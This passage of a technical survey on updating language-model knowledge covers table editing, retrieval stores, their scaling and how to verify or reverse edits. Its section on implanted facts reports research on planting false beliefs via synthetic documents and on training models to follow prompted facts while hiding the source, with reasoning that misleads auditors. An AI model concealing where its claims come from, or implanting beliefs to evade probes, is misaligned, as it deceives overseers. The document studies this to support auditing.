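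These scores come from CounterFact's usual lenient tests. The specificity questions are also about other subjects, so they don't test whether editing the chief executive of Calder Foods changes the model's answer about the company's headquarters.

Results on zsRE show that editing the table does not always do less damage than editing the weights. EngramEdit again had the highest efficacy (97.3) and generalization (93.7), but specificity fell from 41.6 to 38.3. In a closer check of unrelated questions, the model kept only about 87% of the predictions that had been right before the edits. EngramEdit turned 5.3% of all predictions from right to wrong, compared with 2.3% for MoEEdit. MoEEdit also turned more wrong predictions into right ones, which raised its specificity score.

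Cai and colleagues also applied the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases and asked the model the multi-hop questions. When the model answered directly, EngramEdit scored roughly 6%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, EngramEdit scored 36.9% on two-hop questions, 20.1% on three-hop questions and 15.1% on four-hop questions. Its overall score was about 25%, almost three times that of the next-best method. Writing out the steps probably helps because the model then names the intermediate subjects, and the edited entries for those names take effect.

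After 5,000 CounterFact edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six tests of general ability. The largest drop was on MRPC, a test of whether the model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, possibly because the edits changed how the model represents one sentence but not the other. Each test had only 100 questions, and none required a long answer. AlphaEdit's damage to Llama 3 became severe at about 5,000 edits, so it would take a longer run to show that table edits avoid such a decline.

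### Why n-grams are a poor substitute for facts

Most of EngramEdit's failures occur because each address in the table belongs to a sequence of words, and a fact can appear in many sequences. Among 4,000 rewordings that Cai and colleagues had not used for editing, just under 2% contained no n-gram that the editor had changed for that fact. These rewordings accounted for half of all failures to generalize.

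Conversely, an edit can affect unrelated text that contains the edited n-gram. For example, an edit about Bank of America would change the entry for "of America", which the model also uses when it reads "United States of America". The model handled 17,534 unrelated prompts correctly before the edits. It got 567 of them wrong afterwards, and 92% of those 567 contained at least one edited n-gram.

Two edits can also conflict over the same entry, as edits about Bank of America and the Boy Scouts of America would, because both names contain "of America". After 5,000 edits, fewer than 9% of the edited facts shared an n-gram with another edited fact, but those facts accounted for 48 of the 49 edits that failed outright.

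Restricting edits to longer n-grams reduces the overlap with unrelated text, but then more rewordings miss the edit. Cai and colleagues measured this by allowing changes only to n-grams of certain lengths:

| Lengths that the editor may change | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 68.9 | 57.8 | 87.4 |
| 2 tokens | 98.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 tokens | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
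| 1, 2, 3 and 4 tokens | 99.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |

Using lengths 2, 3 and 4 together is a good compromise on this test. It can't help with a question that doesn't name the subject, such as one about "the company that Ruth Amsel used to run", unless the model writes "Calder Foods" before it answers.

### How it compares with a readable store

EngramEdit's saved changes form a list of edited n-grams, so an auditor could see that somebody had changed "Calder Foods". But a person can't read the vector next to that name, so the auditor would have to question the model to find out whether it leads to Peter Novak or someone else. The original table is even harder to inspect because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 600 possible two-token sequences for every row of a 2-gram table, although most of them never occur in real text.

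Cai and colleagues did not test RAG on the same edits, so we can't tell from their results whether a table is a better place for updates than a document store. Li (2026) made the closest comparison in *User as Engram*, writing invented personal facts into gated tables in small models. With 100 facts and questions that used the stored wording, retrieval was almost perfect, while the edited table gave the right answer 68% of the time. On rewordings of 16 facts, the table scored 96.9% and retrieval 75.0%, but only because Li had written each fact into the table under every wording that seemed likely. The answering model had just 339 million parameters, and a larger one might have made better use of the retrieved text.

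Li's experiments also give some evidence that an edit to a gated table can open its own gate, since writing a fact raised the gate at the right position from 0.02 to 0.99. However, when Li wrote the facts at an early layer instead of a later one, recall fell from perfect to about a quarter. Both of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's lookups are in the first half of the model, one of them at the second layer. EngramEdit worked on LongCat even though that model adds its table before the first layer, so an early lookup doesn't rule out successful edits. It is unknown whether they would work as well in DeepSeek's model.

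The comparison with weight editors is incomplete too. Cai and colleagues left out AlphaEdit because its formula changes a single feed-forward matrix and has no rule for dividing an edit among experts. They also report no editing times that can be compared with those for MEMIT or AlphaEdit. As with weight edits, most of the computation should happen before any query, because editing each fact requires generating several prompts and running an optimization.

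## RETRO, MassiveDS and Engram: whether store and model can grow separately

Besides making updates easy, separate storage could let an owner keep adding facts without buying a larger model, or replace the model and keep the facts, because the facts wouldn't have to fit in the reasoning weights. Supporters often say that store and model can scale independently, but this can mean two different things.

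One is independence in cost. If a model has N parameters and its store has size S, the computation for each token is

C(N, S) = C_model(N) + C_store(S)

Store and model are independent in compute if C_store hardly rises as the store's size S grows. Calder Foods could then expand its store from a thousand documents to a million, and its assistant would answer about as quickly as before.

The other is independence in effect. Let L(N, S) be the model's loss, where lower is better. The gain from the store is

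G(N, S) = L(N, 0) − L(N, S)

If G doesn't depend on N, a store helps a small model as much as a large one. L(N, S) is then L(N, 0) minus an amount that depends only on S, so a larger model also brings the same improvement with any store. Calder Foods could try out a bigger document collection on a small model and expect the same gain with a large one.

### RETRO: the same gain at every model size

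DeepMind's RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer) was an early large-scale test of retrieval. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) trained models with about 150 million to 7 billion parameters and gave them a store of up to 1.75 trillion tokens.

RETRO divides its input into chunks of 64 tokens. A small model with fixed weights turns each chunk into a vector, and a search finds the stored chunks with the closest vectors. Extra attention layers let RETRO use those chunks, and the text that followed them in the original documents, while it predicts the next chunk.

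There is good evidence that the store can grow with little extra computation. RETRO retrieves the same number of chunks however large the store is, and search time grows only with the logarithm of the store's size. Searching the full store took 10 milliseconds, and each search serves 64 tokens. Storage still grows, from 215 gigabytes for the Wikipedia index to 93 terabytes for the index of the full collection.

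The benefit of RETRO's store also seemed independent of model size. RETRO's advantage over ordinary models stayed roughly constant across the whole range of sizes, and on some datasets it matched the gain from a tenfold increase in parameters. One sign of dependence was that the smallest model benefited from up to 10 retrieved chunks, and the largest from up to 40.

The gain depended heavily on what was in the store. Borgeaud and colleagues adapted one model to Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and measured its perplexity with different stores:

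| Store | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 1% of the full collection | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| 10% of the full collection | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| Full collection | 1.79 trillion | 3.92 |

Wikipedia did better than a mixed sample more than four times its size. Retrieval raised accuracy from 30.4% to 45.5% on questions from web searches, but it barely helped with summarizing news articles and didn't help with mathematics problems.

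A perplexity of 3.92 is suspiciously low. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute it partly to test articles that remained in the store despite their efforts to remove them. When they evaluated only test chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the retrieved text, RETRO still beat the ordinary models, so they concluded that overlap explained only a modest part of the gain.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, disagreed. They rebuilt a 425-million-parameter RETRO and sorted tokens, rather than whole chunks, by how much of the preceding text matched a retrieved passage. Retrieval lowered the average loss by 11%, but almost all of the gain came from tokens that also appeared in the retrieved text. Retrieval made predictions of the other tokens slightly worse overall. Their model was small and used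 about 2.5% as much data as the original RETRO, so larger versions might do more than copy from the retrieved text.

Someone updating facts wants the model to copy from the store, so if the store names Peter Novak, the model should give that name. But even a small model can copy easily, which may be why RETRO's gain was the same at every size. The gain could vary with model size on tasks that require more than copying.

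### MassiveDS: larger gains on trivia than on exams

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested ordinary RAG at a similar scale. Their store, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, with smaller collections of books, scientific papers, code and other material. The system puts the three best-matching passages in the prompt. These are results for Llama 2 7B:

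| Test | No store | Wikipedia only | All of MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Wikipedia alone produced 66% to 71% of the gain on three of the tests and all of the gain on Natural Questions, whose reference answers come from the same 2018 version of Wikipedia. The other trillion-plus tokens helped most with trivia.

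Overlap with the test text affected perplexity here too. When Shao and colleagues discarded every retrieved document that shared eight consecutive words with the answer text, the improvement shrank but did not disappear, and scores on Natural Questions hardly changed.

The study also found that, on some tasks, the store's benefit clearly depended on the model. Pythia, an older family of models with weak training data, gained about as much from retrieval on trivia and web-search questions as the better-trained OLMo models. On MMLU and MedQA, however, Pythia stayed near random guessing even with 12 billion parameters and the whole store, while OLMo improved. Pythia could apparently find an answer stated in a passage but couldn't use a passage to work one out.

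### Later studies find that the gain depends on the model

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five models with increasing amounts of computation, then let each one search its training text. They asked how much more training a model without retrieval would need to match each model's MMLU score with retrieval.

| Training computation (operations) | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Extra training needed to match |
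|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 times |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 times |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 times |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 times |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 times |

The gain in the middle columns fell from 12 points to under 6, whereas it would have stayed the same if the store and the model had independent effects. The last column, which adjusts for points being harder to gain near the top of the scale, also declined after an initial rise. Removing documents that contained test questions made little difference on MMLU, so leaked questions don't explain the gains. Retrieval helped even though the models had trained on much of the same text, so that text evidently contains a lot of information that the weights can't reproduce.

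The most direct test is by Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and gave them stores of different sizes. They then fitted the formula

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

P is the loss without retrieval, D is the number of training tokens and R is the number of tokens in the store. The rest of the formula is the gain from retrieval, and C, δ, ζ and η are fitted constants. If δ and ζ were both zero, the gain would depend only on R and not on the model. A formula that let the gain depend on the model predicted the results better.

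On seven of nine tests, δ and ζ were positive, meaning that smaller and less-trained models gained more. On Natural Questions, δ was 0.60, so a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text gains about a quarter as much from the same store (10^(−0.60) ≈ 0.25).

But this loss measures only the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. When Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests, the pattern reversed, and larger, better-trained models gained more. Retrieved text on the right subject may raise the probability of several plausible answers at once, and a small model may be unable to identify which one the text supports. Loss and accuracy therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether to pair a large store with a small model, and accuracy is the better guide for an owner who wants correct answers.

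They also found that a store with one token per model parameter, or 3 billion tokens for a 3-billion-parameter model, already gave a median of 91% of the largest gain. Calder Foods may still need to add documents past that point. The stores in the experiment were random samples of web text, whereas a new announcement about Peter Novak is useful because no other document contains it. The experiment also used only one search method and always retrieved five passages.

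Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, measured how much extra text a smaller model needs to match a larger one. They divided 264 million web documents into 12 equal parts and gave Qwen3 models between one and 12 of them. On Natural Questions, the 4-billion-parameter model needed two parts to match the 8-billion model with one. The 0.6-billion model needed six to match the 1.7-billion model, and on TriviaQA it needed ten.

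The 0.6-billion model did worse in these figures because it had a larger gap to close, not because it made poorer use of the store. On Natural Questions, scored by word overlap with the correct answer, it started 8 points behind the next larger model, whereas the 4-billion model started only 2 points behind the next larger one. Doubling the store raised the 0.6-billion model's score by 4.5 points and the 4-billion model's by 3.9. Even with all 12 parts of the store, though, the 0.6-billion model scored 35.6, below the 40.3 that the 4-billion model scored with one part. For all the models, most of the improvement came from the first few parts.

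Ning and colleagues found that a larger store helped mainly because the retrieved passages contained the answer more often. How well models used those passages varied only slightly with model size. Treating the effects of store size and model size as independent is therefore a fair approximation for short factual questions, but a poor one for exams that require reasoning.

Some knowledge also has to stay in the weights. If a manager asks Calder's assistant who must approve a takeover bid, the store may contain the directors' names and the company's rules, but the model has to know what a takeover is before it can search for the right rule or recognise it. In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues rewrote search queries to resemble the correct answers. Results improved on tests that depend heavily on facts but hardly changed on other tests, so better search alone couldn't make up for what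 the models lacked there.

### When a larger store makes answers worse

In most of these experiments, a larger store was more likely to contain the answer, but a company's archive can grow without adding anything relevant to a given question. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, studied this case with 500 questions about an invented company. They kept the documents needed for the answers and a set of misleading ones, and increased the total from 1,144 documents to 511,959. The same 27-billion-parameter model answered every question.

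They compared three ways to search. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval, which RETRO and MassiveDS use, compares vectors. In the third method, an agent opened and searched files step by step, calling the model up to 80 times per question.

| Search method | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Tokens per question, 1,144 documents |
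|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 50.5 | 5,800 |
| Dense retrieval | 58.1 | 29.9 | 4,900 |
| File-searching agent | 77.4 | 30.7 | 226,000 |

With BM25 and dense retrieval, the number of tokens per question hardly changed as the store grew, which again supports the idea that a store can grow without each question taking more compute. The agent, however, already used 343,000 tokens per question at 21,614 documents, and with the full store it used up its 80 calls on 31% of the questions. So whether the idea holds depends on the search method, and it doesn't hold for an agent that has to explore the store.

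All three methods lost at least 24 points, even though every answer was still in the store. In WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues found a milder decline in RAG's accuracy on older updates as new ones arrived. If Calder Foods keeps every draft and duplicate, the retriever must pick the announcement about Novak out of more documents each year. The company can avoid some of this by removing obsolete documents, but the upkeep then grows with the store.

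Dense retrieval also has a mathematical limit. It gives each document one vector and ranks documents by the dot product of that vector with the question's vector. Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers, so that each document is a point on a sheet of paper. The question's vector is then a direction, and the search returns the points that lie furthest that way. Any four documents already cause a problem:

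- If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, it is never the furthest in any direction. No question can rank that document first.
- Otherwise, the points are the corners of a quadrilateral, A, B, C and D in order. No question can return exactly A and C as its top two. The diagonals AC and BD cross, and the score at the crossing point lies between those of A and C and also between those of B and D. That would be impossible if A and C both scored higher than B and D.

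Weller and colleagues proved a general version in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025). For vectors of any fixed length, a large enough collection contains combinations of documents that no question can retrieve together. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per vector, so they can handle far more than four documents. The limit matters most for questions that need a particular combination of documents, such as multi-hop questions. Searching separately for each hop, or adding a keyword search such as BM25, can get around it. The decline that Wang and colleagues measured isn't evidence of this limit, because dense retrieval was already well behind with 1,144 documents and may just have used a weak embedding model.

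### Engram: a cheap table that can't replace the rest of the model

Engram, DeepSeek's lookup table of learned vectors, comes closest to making the work per token independent of the store's size, because the model fetches the same number of rows per token from a table of any size. Cheng and colleagues put a 100-billion-parameter table in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than graphics-card memory. Attaching the table slowed generation by 1.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also fetches its rows from ordinary memory.

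A larger table also improved predictions. Cheng and colleagues kept a 3-billion-parameter model fixed and enlarged its table from about 258,000 entries to 10 million, which added up to 13 billion parameters. Each time the table grew by a given factor, the loss fell by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. They tested only one model size, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gain depends on model size.

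A second experiment does bear on that. Cheng and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, in which most parameters are inactive for any given token. They held the total number of parameters and the computation per token constant, and moved some of the inactive parameters from experts to the table:

P_table = (1 − ρ) · P_inactive

Here ρ is the share of inactive parameters that stays with the experts; the rest go to the table. The larger of two test models had about 8.9 billion inactive parameters. Its loss was 1.7248 with all of them in experts (ρ = 1) and fell to 1.7109 when about 20% went to the table. Moving more to the table raised the loss again, so its plot against ρ forms a U. With roughly 60% in the table, the model did about as well as with no table.

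Moving parameters from the experts to the table eventually raises the loss, so the table can't fully replace the experts. Each does something the other can't do as efficiently. A table returns the same vector for "Calder Foods" in every sentence, whereas an expert can compute something different in each context.

The best split gave 20–25% of the inactive parameters to the table at both model sizes. If this holds for larger models, an owner with a fixed parameter budget should enlarge the table and the model together. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is close to that range, at about 27%. But if ordinary memory is cheap enough that the table hardly counts towards the budget, a bigger table may still be worth having.

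It would be tidy if the table held the facts and the other weights did the reasoning. The test results don't fit that picture. Cheng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model without a table, a second of the same size with 5.7 billion of its parameters in a table, and a third with a larger table added to the same experts:

| Test | No table | 5.7-billion-parameter table | 18.5-billion-parameter table |
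|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The smaller table raised the reasoning score by 5 points, the MMLU score by 3 and the score on obscure facts by only 0.2. Its designers explain that an ordinary model uses its first few layers to identify what a phrase such as "Princess of Wales" refers to. When the table does this instead, the later layers can begin harder processing sooner. Consistent with this, the internal vectors at layer 5 of the model with a table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without one.

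The tiny gain on PopQA shows that experts could have stored about as many facts as the table in the same space. This is compatible with the earlier finding that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash loses 70% of its PopQA score when its table is off, because that finding shows where a trained model keeps its facts. The table also supports reasoning, so changing many entries could affect more than the facts they were meant to update. EngramEdit's tests showed little general damage after 5,000 edits, but none required a long answer.

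### How much room the facts would need

Another argument for a separate store is that it frees space in the weights. The database of the limited memory language models, which held 54.6 million triplets from Wikipedia, allows a rough calculation. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. The parameters needed are therefore

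parameters = (number of triplets × bits per triplet) / 2

A question normally supplies the entity and the relation ("Calder Foods", "chief executive"), so we can assume the weights must store only the value. Picking one of M equally likely values takes log₂ M bits.

| Possible values | Bits per triplet | Parameters for 54.6 million triplets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (such as years) | 10 | 273 million |
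| 1 million (such as people) | 20 | 546 million |
| 1 trillion (such as short phrases) | 40 | 1.09 billion |

This estimate also assumes that every triplet is a separate fact and that no value helps to predict another. Wikipedia contains repeated facts, and many values are easy to guess, so the true number could be lower. It could also be higher, because a model stores a fact efficiently only after seeing it many times in training, and most of these facts are obscure.

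By the middle estimate, storing the facts alone would take 546 million parameters, more than the 382 million in the largest limited memory model. Adding that many ordinary parameters to the model would multiply its computation per token by about 2.4. Moving facts out of a model this size therefore makes a real difference to its capacity, although the lookups also made the model 2.2 times slower per token in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

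Moving Wikipedia's facts out of a large model would free little room. The same 546 million parameters are 8% of a 7-billion-parameter model but only 0.1% of the 552 billion that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has outside its table. A company running a model that large would have a better reason to move the facts if it needed to correct or delete them.

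## Implanted facts: how to check that an update worked and how to undo it

After correcting or deleting a fact, an owner has to check that the change worked, and may later have to reverse it. Suppose Calder Foods has updated its assistant, which now names Peter Novak when asked who the chief executive is. The assistant might still draft a contract for Ruth Amsel to sign, or go back to Amsel's name as soon as a user objects.

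Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) designed tests for failures like these in *Believe It or Not*. The tests measure "belief depth", meaning whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, whether it sticks to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal vectors for the fact resemble those for facts it learned in ordinary training.

### Prompts, weight edits and synthetic documents

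Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were invented news dated after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false versions of earlier events, plausible technical falsehoods, and claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Novak's appointment is most like the invented news, since the model has no training text about it.

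They compared three methods:

- For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the team used the one that worked best.
- For weight editing, the team split a long description of the fact into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the model with AlphaEdit.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The team then trained Llama on them with LoRA, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

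One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The team tested whether the model would use this fact by giving it tasks that depend on it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models usually applied facts implanted by prompting or by training on synthetic documents, but largely failed to apply those implanted with AlphaEdit.

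Only training on the synthetic documents produced facts that reliably survived a challenge. The team told the model that its training had included a falsehood and to answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often stopped treating it as true, while models trained on the documents mostly kept treating it as true unless it was very implausible. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when criticizing a text. Longer reasoning made little difference. A Qwen3-32B model that wrote up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning changed its position in at most 10% of cases.

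The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because the method is made for replacing one name with another, as when a company has a new chief executive, and has no good way to insert a story with several parts. But Gao and colleagues found that AlphaEdit also failed on realistic updates of the kind it was made for once the model reasoned before answering, so the unusual facts in the comparison can't fully explain its failure there.

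Synthetic documents are expensive for routine updates. Writing 40,000 of them with a small Claude model cost about $80 per fact, before any training. At that price, the half a million updates in WikiBigEdit would cost about $40 million. A plausible fact often needs fewer documents, since the effect typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. Variety also matters, because models trained on paraphrases of one description were much worse at using the fact elsewhere than models trained on varied documents. Both answered direct questions about equally well, so a test with only direct questions would miss the difference.

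For the third part of belief depth, the team used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. A probe trained to separate true and false statements of general knowledge classified most implanted facts as true, whether they came from a prompt or from synthetic documents. For a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the team implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, then trained a probe on all but one of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. When the team used synthetic documents to implant the facts, this probe identified most of the false ones, but missed all the invented news and three of the five false versions of earlier events.

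An update about a recent event can therefore look like ordinary knowledge inside the model. An owner wants this from a true update, but it also means that an auditor can't rely on a probe to find a false one. Even when a probe catches an implanted fact, it may be detecting the wording of the synthetic documents. These used words such as "surprising" more often than web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probe exploited this. The same wording let them uncover implanted facts by asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs, but a more careful writer of documents could avoid such words.

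### When the model names its source

RAG also puts facts in the prompt, where models use them but don't hold on to them firmly. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model that would treat any fact between two special tags in its prompt as its own knowledge, so that researchers wouldn't have to train a new model for every fact.

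The first tests measured how often the ordinary Qwen3-8B followed a false fact in the tags, and how often it did so without mentioning the prompt in its answer or its written reasoning. In the main tests, when the model followed a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. In a smaller experiment with 80 facts, it named the source only about three-quarters of the time. It followed the false fact in 30% of all responses in that experiment, and in 8% of all responses it followed the fact without mentioning the prompt.

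Training can largely remove this habit. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about many facts, putting each document's fact in the tags before it. They then asked simple questions about facts not seen in training. The model followed the fact without mentioning the prompt about 54% of the time after training on 100 facts and 76% after 4,000. A further training stage rewarded the model for following the fact and never mentioning the prompt. After that stage, models from three families did both for 74% to 100% of false facts from two public datasets.

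The model's reasoning can mislead readers about where a claim came from. When the tags contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, one trained model wrote that it remembered this and used the date to calculate the company's age. An auditor reading that would look for the error in the weights, although it was in the prompt.

Calder Foods faces the same trade-off, because a fact the model believes more deeply is more useful but harder to trace to its source. If its assistant writes "according to the announcement of 3 March" before giving Novak's name, a reader can check the announcement. But a model that treats the appointment only as something it has read may abandon it when challenged, or fail to apply it when drafting a contract. The company can make tracing easier by logging every record that enters the prompt, though the log won't show which record determined the answer.

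The habit is also harder to remove for recent events. Even after training, the models tended to cite the prompt as the source of facts dated after their training data, apparently because they had no earlier knowledge to draw on. Most real updates involve such facts. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed about 90% of the false facts after the first stage of training, but did so without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time.

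Rewarding a model for not mentioning its prompt also makes such mentions a poor test of belief, because the model may simply learn to leave them out. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into words. When the prompt contained a false fact, the lens showed words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the ordinary model. In the trained models, these words appeared no more than they did for true facts. This is better evidence because the reward didn't depend on the lens, but it covers only a short list of words. The trained models also gave in to a persistent user more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

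### Three checks for an external store

An update to a store works if the record is right, the search retrieves it and the model follows it. Leaving aside answers that are right by luck, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = P(record right) × P(retrieved, if right) × P(followed, if retrieved)

Hypothetical rates of 99%, 95% and 90% multiply to about 85%. The advantage of a store is that its owner can measure each rate separately to find which part needs repair.

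For the first check, a person only has to compare the record with its source, but should also look for other records that depend on the old fact, such as the one that lets Ruth Amsel approve large contracts. For the second, the owner runs a set of questions through the search program, without the language model, and looks for the record in the results. The set has to include questions that don't name Calder Foods, because a single search often misses the record for those, as it did with the multi-hop questions in WikiBigEdit.

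For the third check, the owner puts the correct record in the prompt and sees whether the model uses it. If it doesn't, the main cause is a knowledge conflict, in which the weights still encode Amsel. In Sutradhar and Roger's recent tests, a small model followed text that contradicted its training 30% of the time. The model would probably accept real updates more often, because many of the test facts were absurd, such as New York being the capital of Canada, and a model should resist those. Weaker models also seem to fail this check more often, as Llama 2 did in He and colleagues' tests.

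A model can also fail in the opposite way, by following whatever it reads. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied how six models changed their stated beliefs when someone tried to persuade them over several turns. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, was extremely compliant. A model like that would pass a test that used only correct records, but it would also repeat a forged one. The owner should therefore also test the model on conflicting records, with dates and sources that show which one to trust. Anand's experiments suggest repeating this test after any weight edits, which can make a model worse at judging documents.

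The third check should also include a user who insists that Amsel is still in charge, because prompted models often abandon a fact when challenged.

### What a clean test of the weights can prove

With a weight edit, there is no record to open, so the owner has to rely on questions and internal probes.

Some tools extract information from the edited weights themselves. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name the new answer that a ROME edit had inserted, using only the edited matrix. It was right for 91% to 99% of edits, depending on the model. But it needed training on hundreds of edits made with the same method, and its accuracy for AlphaEdit was below 3%. An auditor who suspects a ROME edit can use it to investigate, but not to certify that the weights are correct.

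So most of the evidence has to come from questions. Suppose an owner draws n questions at random from those that users will ask, and the model answers all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

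p ≈ 3/n

If none of n test questions produces a failure, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 1% for 300 questions and 0.1% for 3,000. The questions must also be independent. Three hundred slight rewordings of "Who runs Calder Foods?" provide much less evidence than 300 questions from real users.

The limit applies only to the kinds of question in the sample. If a share w of users' questions are of a kind that the owner never tested, the model might fail on all of them, and the limit on the overall failure rate becomes

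(1 − w) · 3/n + w

For example, if 300 direct questions produce no failures but a tenth of real questions are multi-hop, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. More direct questions can't bring it below 10%. Weight edits often fail multi-hop tests even when they pass direct ones.

A clean result can also go out of date. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models continued training on text that included some false claims, and a small amount of it was enough to reverse facts they had previously got right. So the owner has to repeat the test after any further training. The same statistics apply to testing the search of an external store and the model's use of its records, but the owner can at least confirm the record itself by reading it.

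### The old fact survives a weight edit

Benz and colleagues examined the internals of an edited GPT-2 XL and found evidence that ROME overrides an old fact without removing it. Recent experiments that recovered the old answers support this.

Youssef and colleagues did so without the original weights. They wrote the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

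W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ROME adds a rank-one matrix that usually dominates the first few terms. The team deleted up to 15 of these terms and checked whether the model again predicted the same next token as before the edit. At the best setting for each model, this worked for 94.5% of edits to GPT-2 XL, about 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing 1,000 MEMIT edits made in one batch was harder, with success rates of 47% to 67%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because an owner without the original model couldn't tell which setting was best.

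Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that many edits depend on the same small set of weights. They trained a mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero, using 3,000 edits for which they knew the old answers. The mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in one layer and made the old answer more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of the ROME and MEMIT edits it had not been trained on.

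The mask couldn't have stored those old answers, since the test facts weren't in its training data. The test used the same ten relations as the training, so the mask might have steered the model towards typical answers, such as a common profession. But the model's top prediction also matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases, which is hard to explain by typical answers alone.

Holmov and colleagues also found that an edited layer adds an unusually strong signal, which draws attention in later layers away from the old fact. The original GPT-2 XL gave its true answers an average probability of 0.045, while the ROME-edited model gave the false answers 0.87. When the team applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

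ROME and MEMIT can leave a fact that they were used to remove recoverable from the model. That may not bother an owner who is removing an outdated fact, but it matters much more if someone has demanded that the company delete personal data.

### Reversing some edits and keeping the others

Deleting the strongest rank-one terms of a matrix removes good edits along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse only chosen edits. They also start with the strongest terms, but they shrink individual entries of the vectors u and v instead of deleting whole terms. Training determines which entries to shrink, so that the model's answers about the chosen facts move towards those of a rough reconstruction of the original model.

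They made 100 edits and then reversed 50 of them. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. "Reversed" is the percentage of the 50 facts chosen for reversal for which the model again predicted the same next token as before any editing. "Kept" is the percentage of the other 50 edits for which the prediction didn't change.

| Editor | CounterFact, reversed | CounterFact, kept | zsRE, reversed | zsRE, kept |
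|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 76 | 84 | 73 | 87 |
| MEMIT | 59 | 55 | 47 | 49 |
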